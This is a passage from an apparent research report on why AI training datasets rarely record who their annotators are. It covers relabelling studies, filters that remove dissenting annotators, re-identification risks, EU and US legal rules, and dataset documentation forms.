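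Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, instead samples many people from a few countries. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected more than 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India. For each country they also built a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Annotators chose among four answers to each prompt, and they worked on both shared prompts and prompts they had written themselves. The shared prompts let researchers compare groups on the same item, while the annotators' own prompts are closer to ordinary use but harder to compare.

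Zhang and colleagues also found that results depend on which answers raters can choose from. When they sampled the candidate answers repeatedly from one model, as is usual, none of the training methods they tried could effectively steer a chatbot towards a given value. If all four answers advise the woman to stand up to her aunties, a rater who would rather keep the peace cannot express that preference, and recording the rater's background would not recover it.

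*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found little difference between demographic groups. Its 550 raters chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. All the groups the researchers recorded chose actions showing a particular trait, such as assertiveness, at similar rates. These rates are averages, so differences on particular scenarios could cancel out, as they did in the toxicity ratings that Goyal and colleagues collected.

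### Relabelling data when nobody recorded the annotators

When a requester has not recorded who the annotators were, researchers can ask people of known background to label the same items again. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *NLPositionality*. They took samples from two existing datasets, one about whether actions are socially acceptable and one about hate speech, and posted them on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers join studies to learn how they compare with other people. The volunteers gave details such as their age, gender, ethnicity, education, native language and country.

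For each demographic group, the team averaged the volunteers' ratings of every item. They then calculated the correlation between those averages and the original labels, or the output of a model such as GPT-4:

r = sum of (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √[sum of (x − mean of x)² × sum of (y − mean of y)²]

Here *x* is a group's average rating of an item and *y* is the item's original label. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

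The team collected 16,299 annotations from 1,096 people in 87 countries. The datasets and models generally matched the judgments of Western, White, college-educated and younger volunteers best, and those of nonbinary people and non-native English speakers least.

These correlations measure whose judgements the labels resemble, not necessarily who supplied the labels. A high correlation with American graduates could mean that the annotators were American graduates, or that annotators elsewhere followed American guidelines. Someone choosing a dataset may find it more useful to know whose judgements the labels resemble than who the annotators were.

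The method can also miss a real difference. If one group rated every comment exactly one point more toxic than the original labels, its correlation would still be 1. And small groups can appear to agree less with a dataset simply because their averages are less reliable. If each item has *n* ratings from a group, and items account for a share *s* of the variance in that group's ratings, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √[n × s / (1 + (n − 1) × s)]

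Suppose two groups both have a true correlation of 0.80 with the labels, and *s* is 0.5. With 20 ratings per item, the larger group would show a correlation of about 0.78. With two, the smaller group would show about 0.65, even though its members hold the same views. An analyst has to allow for this before concluding that a dataset neglects a minority.

The volunteers may not be typical of their groups either, since people who seek out online studies in English probably differ from their neighbours. Relabelling cannot identify the original annotators, show which of them disagreed, or reveal what they would have answered under different instructions. It also requires access to the items, so outsiders could relabel a sample of Anthropic's public comparisons but not the preference data for OpenAI's GPT models, which OpenAI has not published. For those models, researchers can only compare people's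 judgements with the finished chatbot's answers, which also reflect the rest of its training.

### When AI systems do the rating

Developers increasingly use language models to rate answers, which is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In one version, which Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, a model judges or rewrites answers according to a written list of principles. Chalkidis quotes Anthropic's description of these principles as "explicit values", in contrast to the values that human feedback conveys implicitly. Outsiders can read and object to a written principle, which they cannot do with a crowdworker's unexplained preference.

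But the principles still leave much to judgement. If one calls for the more respectful answer about the aunties, the model's judgement of what is respectful depends on its training text, the raters who shaped its earlier training, and the wording of the prompt. If the developer has not disclosed who those raters were, a researcher who uses the model as an annotator cannot report it either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* observes that AI feedback moves decisions from the people who contribute data to the model that judges and whoever prompts it.

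Asking the model repeatedly doesn't provide a panel of annotators. If *n* answers have an average correlation of *c* with one another, they contain about as much information as this many independent answers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Ten answers with a correlation of 0.9 carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Answers from different companies' models may be less alike, and some researchers use the disagreement between them. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), language models replace crowdworkers, and experts revise the labelling instructions on points where the models disagree. The experts' judgement then guides many later labels, and readers can inspect it in the instructions. But if the models all share a misunderstanding, the experts may never see the cases it affects.

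AI systems also check human raters. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a dataset in which people recruited through Prolific judged whether an AI agent's action leaked private information, and explained each choice in writing. A language model then scored how specific the explanations were and flagged poor ones. This helps catch careless work but could also count against people who write less fluently.

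### Models that answer as members of a group

A developer might try to restore the missing variety by prompting a model to answer as, for example, a 60-year-old Hindu woman. Mohammadi and colleagues tested such prompts in 2025 on tweets that people had labelled for sexism. Adding an annotator's demographics to the prompt often failed to bring the models' labels closer to the human labels, and sometimes made the match worse. The models' predictions depended mainly on words in the tweets related to sexism.

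Large gains were unlikely on this task because demographics explained little of the variation in the human labels. Hu and Collier had found in 2024 that these prompts work better where people's traits strongly predict their answers, as with voting, and have limited benefit on most annotation tasks.

A model that fails to predict individuals might still imitate a group's typical answers well. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) tested this more directly in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, using four models and 3,200 people with 16 demographic identities. They compared the models' answers with what members of a group said about themselves and with what outsiders imagined members would say. For several groups, the models' answers were more like the outsiders'. The models' answers also varied less than the members'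 own.

Wang and colleagues trace both problems to training. Online text seldom shows who wrote it, so a model learns what outsiders say about a group along with what its members say. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which reduces variety. A model asked for the view of a British South Asian woman might therefore give a stock opinion about aunties, and leave out the views of women who find the joke affectionate and of those who find it tiresome.

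These tests used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may imitate groups more accurately. To find out, a developer would have to compare a model's answers with those of real group members on the same items, which requires annotators whose backgrounds are recorded.

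## Why research teams do not collect the information

People who commission labels mostly accept that annotators' backgrounds can affect the data, but they rarely plan for it. They tend to design tasks around one correct answer and treat disagreement as poor work. Many hire through platforms that provide little information about the workers. Leaving out annotators' backgrounds may do little harm when a task has checkable answers.

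### Designing for one correct answer

Collecting several labels for each item helps requesters catch crowdworkers who click at random to finish sooner, because their answers can be compared with other people's. Fleisig and colleagues identify concern about this kind of spam as a major reason why requesters measure agreement and merge labels. But the comparison works only if careful people would all give the same answer.

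Arzberger and colleagues observe that developers routinely treat annotators as interchangeable instruments for collecting "objective" labels. This would make sense if careful people all gave the same answer, because it wouldn't matter which of them a team hired.

Scheuerman and colleagues examined 114 publications on image and video datasets for *Do Datasets Have Politics?* and found that dataset authors valued "impartiality" over positionality. Dataset authors often explained how they had kept human bias out of their data, but did not discuss how their own positions had shaped it. They mostly used "bias" to mean choosing unrepresentative pictures or letting personal opinion affect a label.

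For example, a paper on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, gives two reasons for needing quality control. Annotators make mistakes or ignore instructions, and they "do not always agree with each other", especially about subtle or confusing categories. The quality control thus treated both carelessness and honest disagreement as problems.

The team behind PASCAL VOC, another well-known image dataset, had an organiser check every annotation, partly to find objects that annotators had missed. This was a reasonable way to find omissions, but it also gave the organisers the final decision on doubtful cases. The team called its photographs "unbiased" because computer vision researchers had not taken or selected them. This sense of bias did not cover the photographers' own habits, such as what they thought worth photographing.

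Dataset authors say more about annotators who have professional qualifications. The paper on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of faces for testing gender classification software, states that a board-certified surgical dermatologist provided its reference labels. Such a credential makes labels look more reliable. Mentioning an annotator's religion or ethnicity might make labels look less reliable in a field that treats personal viewpoints as a source of error, so authors have a reason to leave it out.

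Scheuerman and colleagues studied what authors published, so they cannot show what the authors thought privately. They also concede that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently.

### Barriers that practitioners describe

For *Annotator Diversity in Data Practices* (2023), Kapania, Taylor and Ding Wang of Google Research interviewed 16 machine-learning practitioners and surveyed 44. Most survey respondents recognised that annotators' diversity affects dataset quality, but few considered a range of backgrounds when recruiting. They often chose annotators by language or location, and rarely by experience of the subject. Wang's summary of the study, *A hunt for the Snark* (2023), describes what stopped them from considering a range of backgrounds.

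Many practitioners did not know who their annotators were. They recruited through outside platforms, and legal constraints and deadlines limited what they could find out. Privacy concerns also made them reluctant to collect sensitive details. Some had to consider annotators' wellbeing, particularly when the material was harmful. For example, a team that recruits Muslim annotators to label anti-Muslim posts asks them to read abuse aimed at people like themselves.

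Practitioners also had little contact with annotators once work began. Distance and time differences made communication difficult, and practitioners had limited power to fix problems with the platforms. When labels conflicted and a deadline was close, practitioners often resolved the conflict themselves. A developer could therefore overrule the annotator who found the comment about the aunties harmless without learning why she disagreed.

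Annotator diversity also competed with other goals. Teams were under pressure to build larger datasets and better-performing models quickly and cheaply. Teams working on new applications wanted a basic working product before they thought about who had labelled the data. Setting up an annotation process was already expensive, and the systems that used the labels were designed to take one definitive answer per item.

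Even practitioners who wanted a varied group of annotators had trouble deciding which social categories mattered and justifying the cost. Research on annotators' demographics is of limited help, because the effects on labels are often small and vary by item. The few practitioners who recruited people from diverse backgrounds hoped that a range of perspectives would produce a neutral model. A team with that aim might merge all the answers and see no need to publish who gave which.

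Some practitioners saw no problem to solve because they considered their tasks objective or thought that training could make annotators objective. They split the work into simple, repeatable steps and blamed disagreement on unclear guidelines or on annotators' lack of knowledge or motivation. Fleisig and colleagues quote Kapania's finding that practitioners could not distinguish "minority opinions from 'noise' that deviated from instructions".

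The study is small, and people may give more respectable reasons than their real ones. Some of the barriers also depend on earlier choices. Rastogi and colleagues used Prolific to recruit annotators by gender, age and ethnicity, so a requester who cannot see who the annotators are may have chosen a platform, or a way of using it, that hides this information. But the alternatives may cost more, and a company with a long contract cannot easily switch.

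### Guessing who the workers are

The requesters interviewed for *The Problems with Proxies* were often vague about whom they had hired. The study covers 52 requesters in the United States, 38 of whom posted tasks for research and 14 for commercial products. Forty-six had used Amazon Mechanical Turk, where requesters can see almost nothing about individual workers.

Many of the requesters assumed that the workers were "the general public". One had "no idea" who was completing the tasks, and another thought of them as strangers whose backgrounds did not matter. A third often exchanged messages with a few workers who received disability benefits and came to imagine that many others did too, but realised that this impression came from the people who wrote most often.

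Requesters who did care about workers' identity relied on indirect signs of it. One needed speakers of particular kinds of English and filtered workers by country, knowing that they could disguise their location. Another posted tasks during working hours in the countries of interest, then judged from workers' writing whether their "ethnic background" fitted. Requesters can report a country filter in a paper, but guessing someone's background from their writing does not give them a demographic record.

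Requesters had mostly learned informally how to hire workers. Seventeen had learned from colleagues or collaborators, 15 had looked for advice through search engines, and only three had received direct support from a platform company. If a laboratory has never asked annotators about themselves, a new member who copies its old task forms probably won't ask either.

The requesters paid most attention to workers as people when something went wrong. They blamed poor data on "bad actors" but praised "good data" without asking who had produced it, and nobody in the 52 interviews described an individual worker as good. A requester whose project goes smoothly may therefore have no reason to wonder who did the work.

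These interviews illustrate common habits, but the proportions may not hold for requesters in general. Graduate students conducted most of the interviews and found participants partly through their own professional networks. The interviews also rely on requesters' own accounts, which may differ from what they did.

### Filtering out people who disagree

When requesters fear bad actors, they screen workers before and after a task. The requesters in *The Problems with Proxies* set minimum approval ratings of 95, 98 or 99 per cent and required from 50 to 1,000 previous tasks. One wanted to reach the general public but accepted only workers with ratings of at least 99 per cent. Some also treated the most common answer as correct and rejected work that differed from it.

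Rejecting annotators who disagree with the majority can remove a whole group of them. Suppose ten people label 100 comments, of which 70 are plainly toxic or harmless and 30 are complaints about relatives. Eight annotators generally read the complaints as toxic, while two who grew up with such talk read them as harmless. One of the eight labels every fifth comment at random and gets about 10 of those 20 wrong.

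| Annotators | Matches with majority on 70 clear comments | Matches on 30 family comments | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven careful annotators who find the family comments toxic | 70 | 30 | 100% |
| One careless annotator | 63 | 27 | 90% |
| Two careful annotators who find the family comments harmless | 70 | 0 | 70% |

If the team removes everyone who matches the majority less than 80 per cent of the time, it loses both annotators who know this kind of talk and keeps the careless one. Average agreement between pairs of annotators rises from about 88 to 97.5 per cent, so the dataset looks better. The team sees the two people it removed only as unreliable workers, but if it had recorded annotators' backgrounds, it could have noticed that they had something in common.

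Real groups seldom divide so neatly, but a filter can have a strong effect even when their answers overlap. Suppose 80 per cent of a large pool belongs to one group, whose members each have a 60 per cent chance of calling a family comment toxic. The other 20 per cent each have a 40 per cent chance. Across the whole pool, 56 per cent of answers are "toxic", so "toxic" becomes the majority label on all 30 family comments.

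Everyone labels the 70 clear comments correctly, and the requester keeps people who match the majority on at least 85 of the 100. An annotator therefore has to match it on 15 of the 30 family comments. About 90 per cent of the first group would pass, compared with 18 per cent of the second:

second group's share after filtering = (0.20 × 0.18) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.18) ≈ 5 per cent

The second group falls from a fifth of the pool to about a twentieth, although its members were no less careful than anyone else.

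Rejections also count against workers on other projects. A worker whose first 100 tasks were all approved would fall below a 98 per cent approval threshold after three rejections. According to Munir and colleagues, workers often report that requesters disapprove of subjectivity and that annotators can lose payment for departing from instructions. Workers who expect this may give the answer they think the majority will give, and their disagreement then goes unrecorded.

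A requester can catch careless workers without penalising dissent. In the first example, a test with a 95 per cent pass mark on the 70 clear comments would remove the careless annotator and keep the two dissenters. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest checking whether annotators give the same label when they see an item twice. Someone who clicks at random will often contradict an earlier answer, but someone with an unusual but settled opinion usually won't.

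### What gets published

A team that collects annotators' backgrounds may find little use for them after merging the labels, because nobody can then compare how different groups answered. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran et al., 2021) showed that merging may favour some individual and group perspectives over others. Fleisig and colleagues cite its finding that merged labels agreed disproportionately with White annotators. A team that keeps only the merged labels cannot check for this problem, so it may never see a reason to publish backgrounds.

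Developers who keep each annotator's labels separate can use methods such as jury learning, which Munir and colleagues describe. In jury learning, a developer chooses the mix of people whose judgements a model should predict. In one experiment, changing that mix altered 14 per cent of decisions about whether comments were toxic. But even researchers who value disagreement usually test their models against majority labels, according to a 2022 review by Plank that Fleisig and colleagues cite. A model that predicts minority views well may score no higher on such a test.

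Page limits are a weaker explanation. Conference papers are short, but a basic description of annotators takes little space. The Child Affective Facial Expression set describes its annotators in only two sentences. Many conferences also allow appendices. Page limits do force authors to choose what goes in the main text, and their choices depend on what they expect reviewers to reward.

Computer vision researchers have had good reason to think that reviewers reward new models. Of the 114 publications that Scheuerman and colleagues examined, 97 presented a new algorithm, and only 15 were devoted entirely to documenting a dataset. On average, 41 per cent of a paper's paragraphs described the data, but in most papers either almost all or almost none did. Scheuerman and colleagues say that leading conferences and journals seldom publish papers about data alone. Their sample contains only released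 work, so it cannot show how many such papers reviewers rejected.

Authors also took pride in spending little on annotation. One team reported building its dataset through Mechanical Turk for less than $250. Asking annotators about themselves adds paid time to a project like this without adding labels.

These incentives have started to change. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a track for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers could publish data without a new model. Inside companies, data work may still bring little recognition. Munir and colleagues report that organisations treat it as a low-status commodity passed between teams, and that their documentation mainly serves internal maintenance.

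### When identity may not matter

For some tasks, a team can reasonably argue that readers would learn very little from annotators' backgrounds. If annotators draw boxes around buses, the team can measure how closely each box fits the bus. Once readers know how accurate the boxes are, knowing the annotators' ages adds almost nothing. Asking for personal details would take up annotators' time and put their privacy at risk for little benefit.

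This argument can hold even when background is related to accuracy, as it was in Pei and Jurgens's reading-comprehension task. A requester who has everyone's test scores does not need to guess their ability from their education.

For prescriptive tasks, readers may also learn more from the guidelines than from a demographic table, because detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement in an experiment by Röttger and colleagues. The purpose of a task can affect labels too. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. They were less likely to find a violation than a match. Readers who knew the annotators' ages but not the question they were asked would misunderstand the labels.

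The defence works best when someone can check the answers independently, or when the rules leave few cases to judgement. Many apparently simple tasks do not meet these conditions. People in different regions use different names for the same object, and annotators disagree about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. Fleisig and colleagues also describe "errors" that Venezuelan image labellers made because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations. An accuracy score would show only the mistakes, but knowing the workers' first language would help to explain them.

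Accuracy checks are also only as good as the reference answers. Munir and colleagues cite research on text simplification (rewriting a text so that more people can understand it) in which academic and clinical experts often overestimated how much people with intellectual disabilities would understand. A team of experts could follow the guidelines, agree with one another and score perfectly against an expert's answers, yet still approve texts that the intended readers cannot understand. One of the most useful facts about such a dataset would be whether the annotators had intellectual disabilities.

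A team that never records annotators' backgrounds cannot test its belief that they make no difference to the labels. A pilot study with annotators whose backgrounds are known could provide some evidence, although a small one might miss differences that affect only a few items.

Some research teams defend not recording annotators' social identity by saying that their guidelines, training and accuracy checks tell readers more. These teams need to publish those details, which many papers also omit. The defence also doesn't apply to tasks that ask people what they personally find hateful or funny, because the answers depend on whom the team asked.

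## Privacy, law and the risks to annotators

Publishing the ages and genders of 500 annotators as totals puts hardly anyone at risk. The risk grows when the group is small or someone in it has a rare trait, and it grows most when a dataset links each person's traits to their labels. Researchers need those links to compare groups. Privacy is therefore a good reason to withhold some details about annotators, but it explains only part of what papers leave out.

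### How a description can identify someone

Re-identification means working out who a person is from data that does not name them. It usually requires combining a published record with something the reader already knows. If a dataset lists one annotator as a Javanese man in his thirties, a reader who knows a man of that description who worked on the dataset can identify him.

A common measure of this risk is k-anonymity, which the computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998. A dataset is k-anonymous if each person in it shares their recorded traits with at least k − 1 others. If k is 5, a reader who knows all of someone's recorded traits can't narrow them down to fewer than five records. At least one person has a unique combination of traits if the dataset only satisfies k = 1.

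*Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 annotators, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint that description as an example of thorough reporting. The project began with a Singapore forum, but about 84 per cent of the comments came from an Indonesian one, which fits the mostly Indonesian team. The table gives k for each trait, counting a refusal to answer as a separate group.

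| Trait | Annotators | k |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 8 aged 18–29, 6 aged 30–39 | 6 |
| Gender | 10 women, 4 men | 4 |
| Nationality | 11 Indonesian, 2 Malaysian, 1 not given | 1 |
| Ethnicity | 2 each Chinese, Malay, Gorontalo and Asian; 1 each Minang, Javanese, from Flores, from Sumatra, mixed and not given | 1 |

Five of the 14 annotators each stated an ethnicity that no other annotator did. Haber and colleagues reported each trait separately, so a reader cannot tell whether the Javanese annotator is a man or a woman. A file that listed each annotator's traits together in one row would reveal this.

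Adding age and gender to such a file would also expose most of the eight annotators who share an ethnicity with one other person. Two people picked at random from this team have the same gender with probability 51/91 and belong to the same age band with probability 43/91. If the traits are unrelated, the chance that a pair matches on both is:

51/91 × 43/91 ≈ 0.26

About six of the eight would therefore become unique. With the five who were already unique, that makes about 11 of the 13 annotators who stated an ethnicity.

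Larger groups are safer only if the description stays short. Adding four levels of education and ten regions to the 30 groups in the DIVE image dataset would give 1,200 possible combinations of traits. If its 637 raters fell into these at random, the share with a combination to themselves would be:

(1 − 1/1,200)^636 ≈ 59 per cent

Real traits are distributed less evenly, so people with common combinations would be safer than this and people with rare ones more exposed.

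### What a reader could learn from the labels

Haber and colleagues released every annotator's labels under anonymised ID numbers so that others could study disagreement. Each of the 15,000 comments received three labels, and the average annotator supplied about 3,200. On roughly half the comments, one annotator disagreed with the other two about whether there was an attack, an average of about 540 such disagreements per annotator.

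The paper gives the annotators' traits only as totals, and Haber and colleagues state that they release no identifiable information. If the file also showed the ethnicity behind each ID number, anyone who knew the Javanese annotator could look up all of that person's answers. Similarly, if a woman told a colleague that she was the one who found the comment about the aunties harmless, he could find that answer in a file with traits attached and read her religion or sexual orientation from the same row.

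A high k does not always prevent this. If five women in their thirties worked on a dataset and the file records all five as having a disability, a reader who knows one of them learns of her disability without finding out which row is hers.

ID numbers alone can also reveal information about annotators, because they link each person's answers. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, describe a study in which Geva and colleagues used datasets with anonymised worker IDs to train models to predict which crowdworker had written a given text. Geva's team did not try to name anyone, but a similar method might link a worker's writing in one dataset to signed writing elsewhere.

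### Who could use the information

Most strangers have no reason to identify an annotator, but an employer or client has more of a motive and often holds the list that matches names to ID numbers. K-anonymity offers no protection against someone with that list. A manager could treat 540 disagreements as evidence of poor work. Haber and colleagues' annotators also had to mark attacks on governments and political parties, and an official might take a label on such a comment as the annotator's political opinion. The inference would be weak, since the annotators were applying guidelines, but the annotator could still suffer for it.

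Requesters and platforms can use what they learn about annotators against them. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94 per cent of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. They add that requesters can block workers who give them feedback, and that Mechanical Turk users have reportedly lost access to their accounts after criticising Amazon. Some platforms let requesters exclude workers from whole countries. A requester who could see workers' religion or health could exclude people on those grounds too.

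Colleagues can identify an annotator from very little demographic information. At an outsourcing company with a few dozen annotators, "woman, over 50, from Syria" may be enough. For an annotator who has not told her colleagues that she is gay, the main risk is that the entry for sexual orientation will reveal it to them, regardless of how she labelled the data.

### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations established in the EU even when their annotators live elsewhere. A requester needs a legal ground to process any personal data, usually consent, a contract with the person, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override.

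For some traits, Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, adds a general prohibition with exceptions. These special categories are:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- health, sex life and sexual orientation
- genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone

Age, gender, nationality, education and native language are not on the list, so a requester can record them on an ordinary legal basis. But the article covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or beliefs, and an unlisted trait may reveal either. For example, recording that an annotator grew up speaking Javanese comes close to recording their ethnicity.

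The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous information. Totals for a large group usually qualify as anonymous, but labels listed under ID numbers remain personal data for a requester who keeps a record of which name matches each number.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists ten exceptions to the prohibition. Most, such as those for legal claims and public health, have little to do with annotation. The employment exception concerns duties and rights under employment and social security law, which do not include describing a dataset. The exception for research and statistics looks more useful, but it needs a basis in EU or national law and appropriate safeguards. A university studying how religion affects labels could probably rely on it more easily than a company labelling data for a product.

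That leaves explicit consent, which the person must give for specified purposes. An annotator who agrees to state her ethnicity so that a requester can balance a team has not agreed to its publication. Consent must also be free, and under the GDPR's explanatory recitals it is not a valid ground where there is a clear imbalance of power. In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, called employees' consent problematic because people who depend on an employer can seldom refuse without fearing the consequences. It accepted such consent only in exceptional cases where refusing has no adverse effect.

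Many crowdworkers are legally contractors, but a requester who can reject their work has power over them similar to an employer's. If some annotators decline to give personal details and keep the job, that is one sign that consent is real. In Haber and colleagues' survey, one annotator declined to state a nationality and one declined to state an ethnicity, and the published labels still come from all 14 annotators.

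These rules may change. On 1 July 2026 the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that a proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

### The AI Act's provision on bias

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, separately permits the use of special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The original version, Article 10(5), which Van Bekkum (2025) analyses in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced it with Article 4a, which extends the permission to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems. The change entered into force on 27 July, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

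Article 4a does not mention annotators, but its wording seems broad enough to include them. Suppose a developer suspects that a filter removes harmless posts by Muslims because hardly any of its annotators were Muslim. The developer could try to justify checking the annotators' religion, because the suspected bias might lead to illegal discrimination. Several conditions would apply:

- The check must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for it.
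- The developer must limit reuse of the data, secure it and control who has access.
- No other party may receive or see the data.
- The developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends first.
- The developer must record why the processing was necessary.

In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the test of strict necessity, as the National Law Review reported.

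A developer could meet these conditions in a private bias check, and could presumably publish a result that identified nobody. But it could not use Article 4a to release a dataset with annotators' religion beside their labels. The ban on sharing also makes the check harder when labelling is outsourced, because the labelling company knows who the annotators are and the developer has the model to test. For systems that are not high-risk, the article permits a bias check but does not require one.

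### When American research rules cover annotators

In the United States, regulations called the Common Rule govern research on people. They apply to institutions that accept federal money or have agreed to follow them, so many private companies are exempt. Under these regulations, researchers who study human subjects must submit their plans to an institutional review board (IRB), an ethics committee that considers the risks to participants.

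A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. The researcher must either get the information by interacting with the person and then use or analyse it, or handle private information that identifies the person. According to Kaushik and colleagues, whether annotators count as human subjects depends on whether the information is about them or merely comes from them.

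When crowdworkers mark the nouns and verbs in a sentence, the researcher learns about the sentence rather than the workers, who are closer to research assistants than to human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues point out that researchers often do such labelling themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves. Supplying information can't be enough to make someone a subject, because then every member of a research team would be one.

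In one study, researchers asked crowdworkers to write truths and lies, recorded their ages and genders, and analysed how deception varied with both. Those workers were clearly human subjects. By the same reasoning, so are annotators whose labels a team compares by ethnicity or religion. It is less clear whether annotators are human subjects when a team only publishes a table of their ages and genders, because the team's findings may not be about them.

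Universities disagree about what counts as human subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which questions about things, such as a cafeteria menu, may not count. Loyola University's guidance includes almost any interaction that leads to publication. In a 2021 paper, Shmueli and colleagues suggest treating all crowdwork in machine learning as human subjects research. They found that only 14 of 703 language-processing papers using crowdwork (about 2 per cent) mentioned IRB review or an exemption.

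Much annotation research would qualify for an exemption from full review, but an IRB has to confirm this. A study can qualify if it records answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants, or if disclosing the answers would not reasonably expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, education, job prospects or reputation. A study in which a small team labels political abuse could fail both tests if its records show rare ethnicities next to individual labels.

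A team that asks annotators nothing about themselves may therefore avoid an ethics review that a more careful team must undergo. Kaushik and colleagues also identify a loophole in the rules. One team can collect labels and release them under anonymised IDs without analysing the workers, and a second team can then analyse the workers without having met them. It is possible that neither study would need review, although a single team doing both would. Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the rule, so that anyone planning to publish data that could answer questions about annotators would need approval before collecting it.

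They do not want to class every annotator as a human subject, and argue that labour law should protect those who are not. Labour law gives American crowdworkers little protection. Díaz and colleagues noted in 2022 that the federal minimum wage did not apply to these workers because they were independent contractors.

### What workers think about being asked

The most direct evidence comes from *Privacy, Power, and Invisible Labor on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2019), for which Shruti Sannon and Dan Cosley interviewed 14 workers about tasks that asked for personal information. The workers weighed the pay, the requester's reputation, the purpose of the question and how sensitive the question felt. When they were uneasy, some abandoned the task and went unpaid for the time they had spent on it, while others gave false answers and risked having their work rejected.

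False answers are a problem for documentation as well as for workers. If people who fear discrimination report a safer religion or nationality, the published table will undercount the groups that researchers most want to find. Workers may also claim a trait they don't have to qualify for a task, which would cause an overcount.

Fourteen interviews cannot show how common these worries are, and response rates are hard to interpret. Fewer than half of OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors answered its demographic survey, but the others may have been busy or have left. The PRISM participants described themselves, but they had joined a study openly about people's backgrounds and values. Someone hired to label comments, however, may wonder why a client wants to know her religion.

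### How far privacy justifies leaving details out

Teams that never meant to ask annotators about their identity can also use privacy as an excuse. Across all the tasks that Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited, authors mentioned training for 18.7 per cent and made usable guidelines available for 34.1 per cent. Privacy cannot explain these gaps, because neither detail reveals anything personal. Authors reported ages for even fewer tasks, 5.4 per cent. Privacy may explain some of that difference, but authors may also have thought age irrelevant.

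Several safeguards reduce the risk but limit how the data can be used. A team can publish only totals, but then others cannot compare groups. It can also merge small categories. Combining Haber and colleagues' Minang, Javanese, Gorontalo, Flores and Sumatran annotators into one group of six would hide each of them, but also any differences between them. Alternatively, the team can compare the groups itself and publish the result, or share the full file only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

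These measures protect annotators mainly from outsiders. An employer who assigned the ID numbers can still read the answers unless someone independent collects and keeps the personal details. Reporting only totals also does little to protect people whose names are already public. Kunilovskaya and colleagues describe their 12 annotators as a group of five women and seven men that includes two professors, and they list five countries of origin without saying how many people came from each. But some of the annotators also co-wrote the paper, so a reader could probably work out who several of them are.

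The case for privacy is weakest for totals of age, gender or education in a group of several hundred, and strongest for small teams working on religion, sexuality or politics, where annotators' backgrounds are most likely to matter and exposure could do the most harm. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that demands for fuller reporting should not lead authors to collect sensitive data when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe. A team labelling anti-gay abuse in a country where homosexuality is a crime should probably keep no record of its annotators' sexual orientation. It can still state that it chose not to ask, publish its guidelines and explain how it settled disagreements.

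## What documentation forms and checklists ask

Most dataset documentation forms ask for some facts about annotators' backgrounds, but only CrowdWorkSheets asks directly whether those backgrounds affected the labels. The main checklist in natural language processing also covers annotators' demographics, though authors may answer "no" if they explain why. An audit found no substantial jump in the quality of annotation reporting after the checklist appeared.

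### Forms for describing a dataset

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed Data Statements in 2018 as a standard way to describe language data. One section covers the annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. It also covers the people who wrote the annotation guidelines, whose judgement matters most in prescriptive annotation. Later versions keep a section on annotators.

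Datasheets for Datasets, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is a longer list of questions for any kind of data. Developers state whether students, crowdworkers or contractors collected the data, and how much those workers were paid. A question about age and gender covers the people the data describe, such as those in a set of photographs, so a developer can answer every question without revealing anything about the annotators' identities. Gebru and colleagues hoped datasheets would help people without access to a dataset build a similar one, but someone trying to do this with toxicity labels would have to guess what kinds of annotators to recruit.

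Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google introduced Data Cards in 2022. Their template has fields for annotators' languages, locations and genders, as well as their expertise and the platform they worked on.

The table compares these forms with CrowdWorkSheets and with the requirements of the ACL and NeurIPS conferences.

| Form | Annotators' demographics | Recruitment | Pay | Instructions | Whether identity affected the labels |
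|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Statements (2018) | Yes, and guideline writers' | No | No | No | No |
| Datasheets for Datasets | No | Type of worker | Yes | No | No |
| Data Cards | Language, location, gender | Platform and expertise | No | Yes | No |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Totals, if the developer has them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
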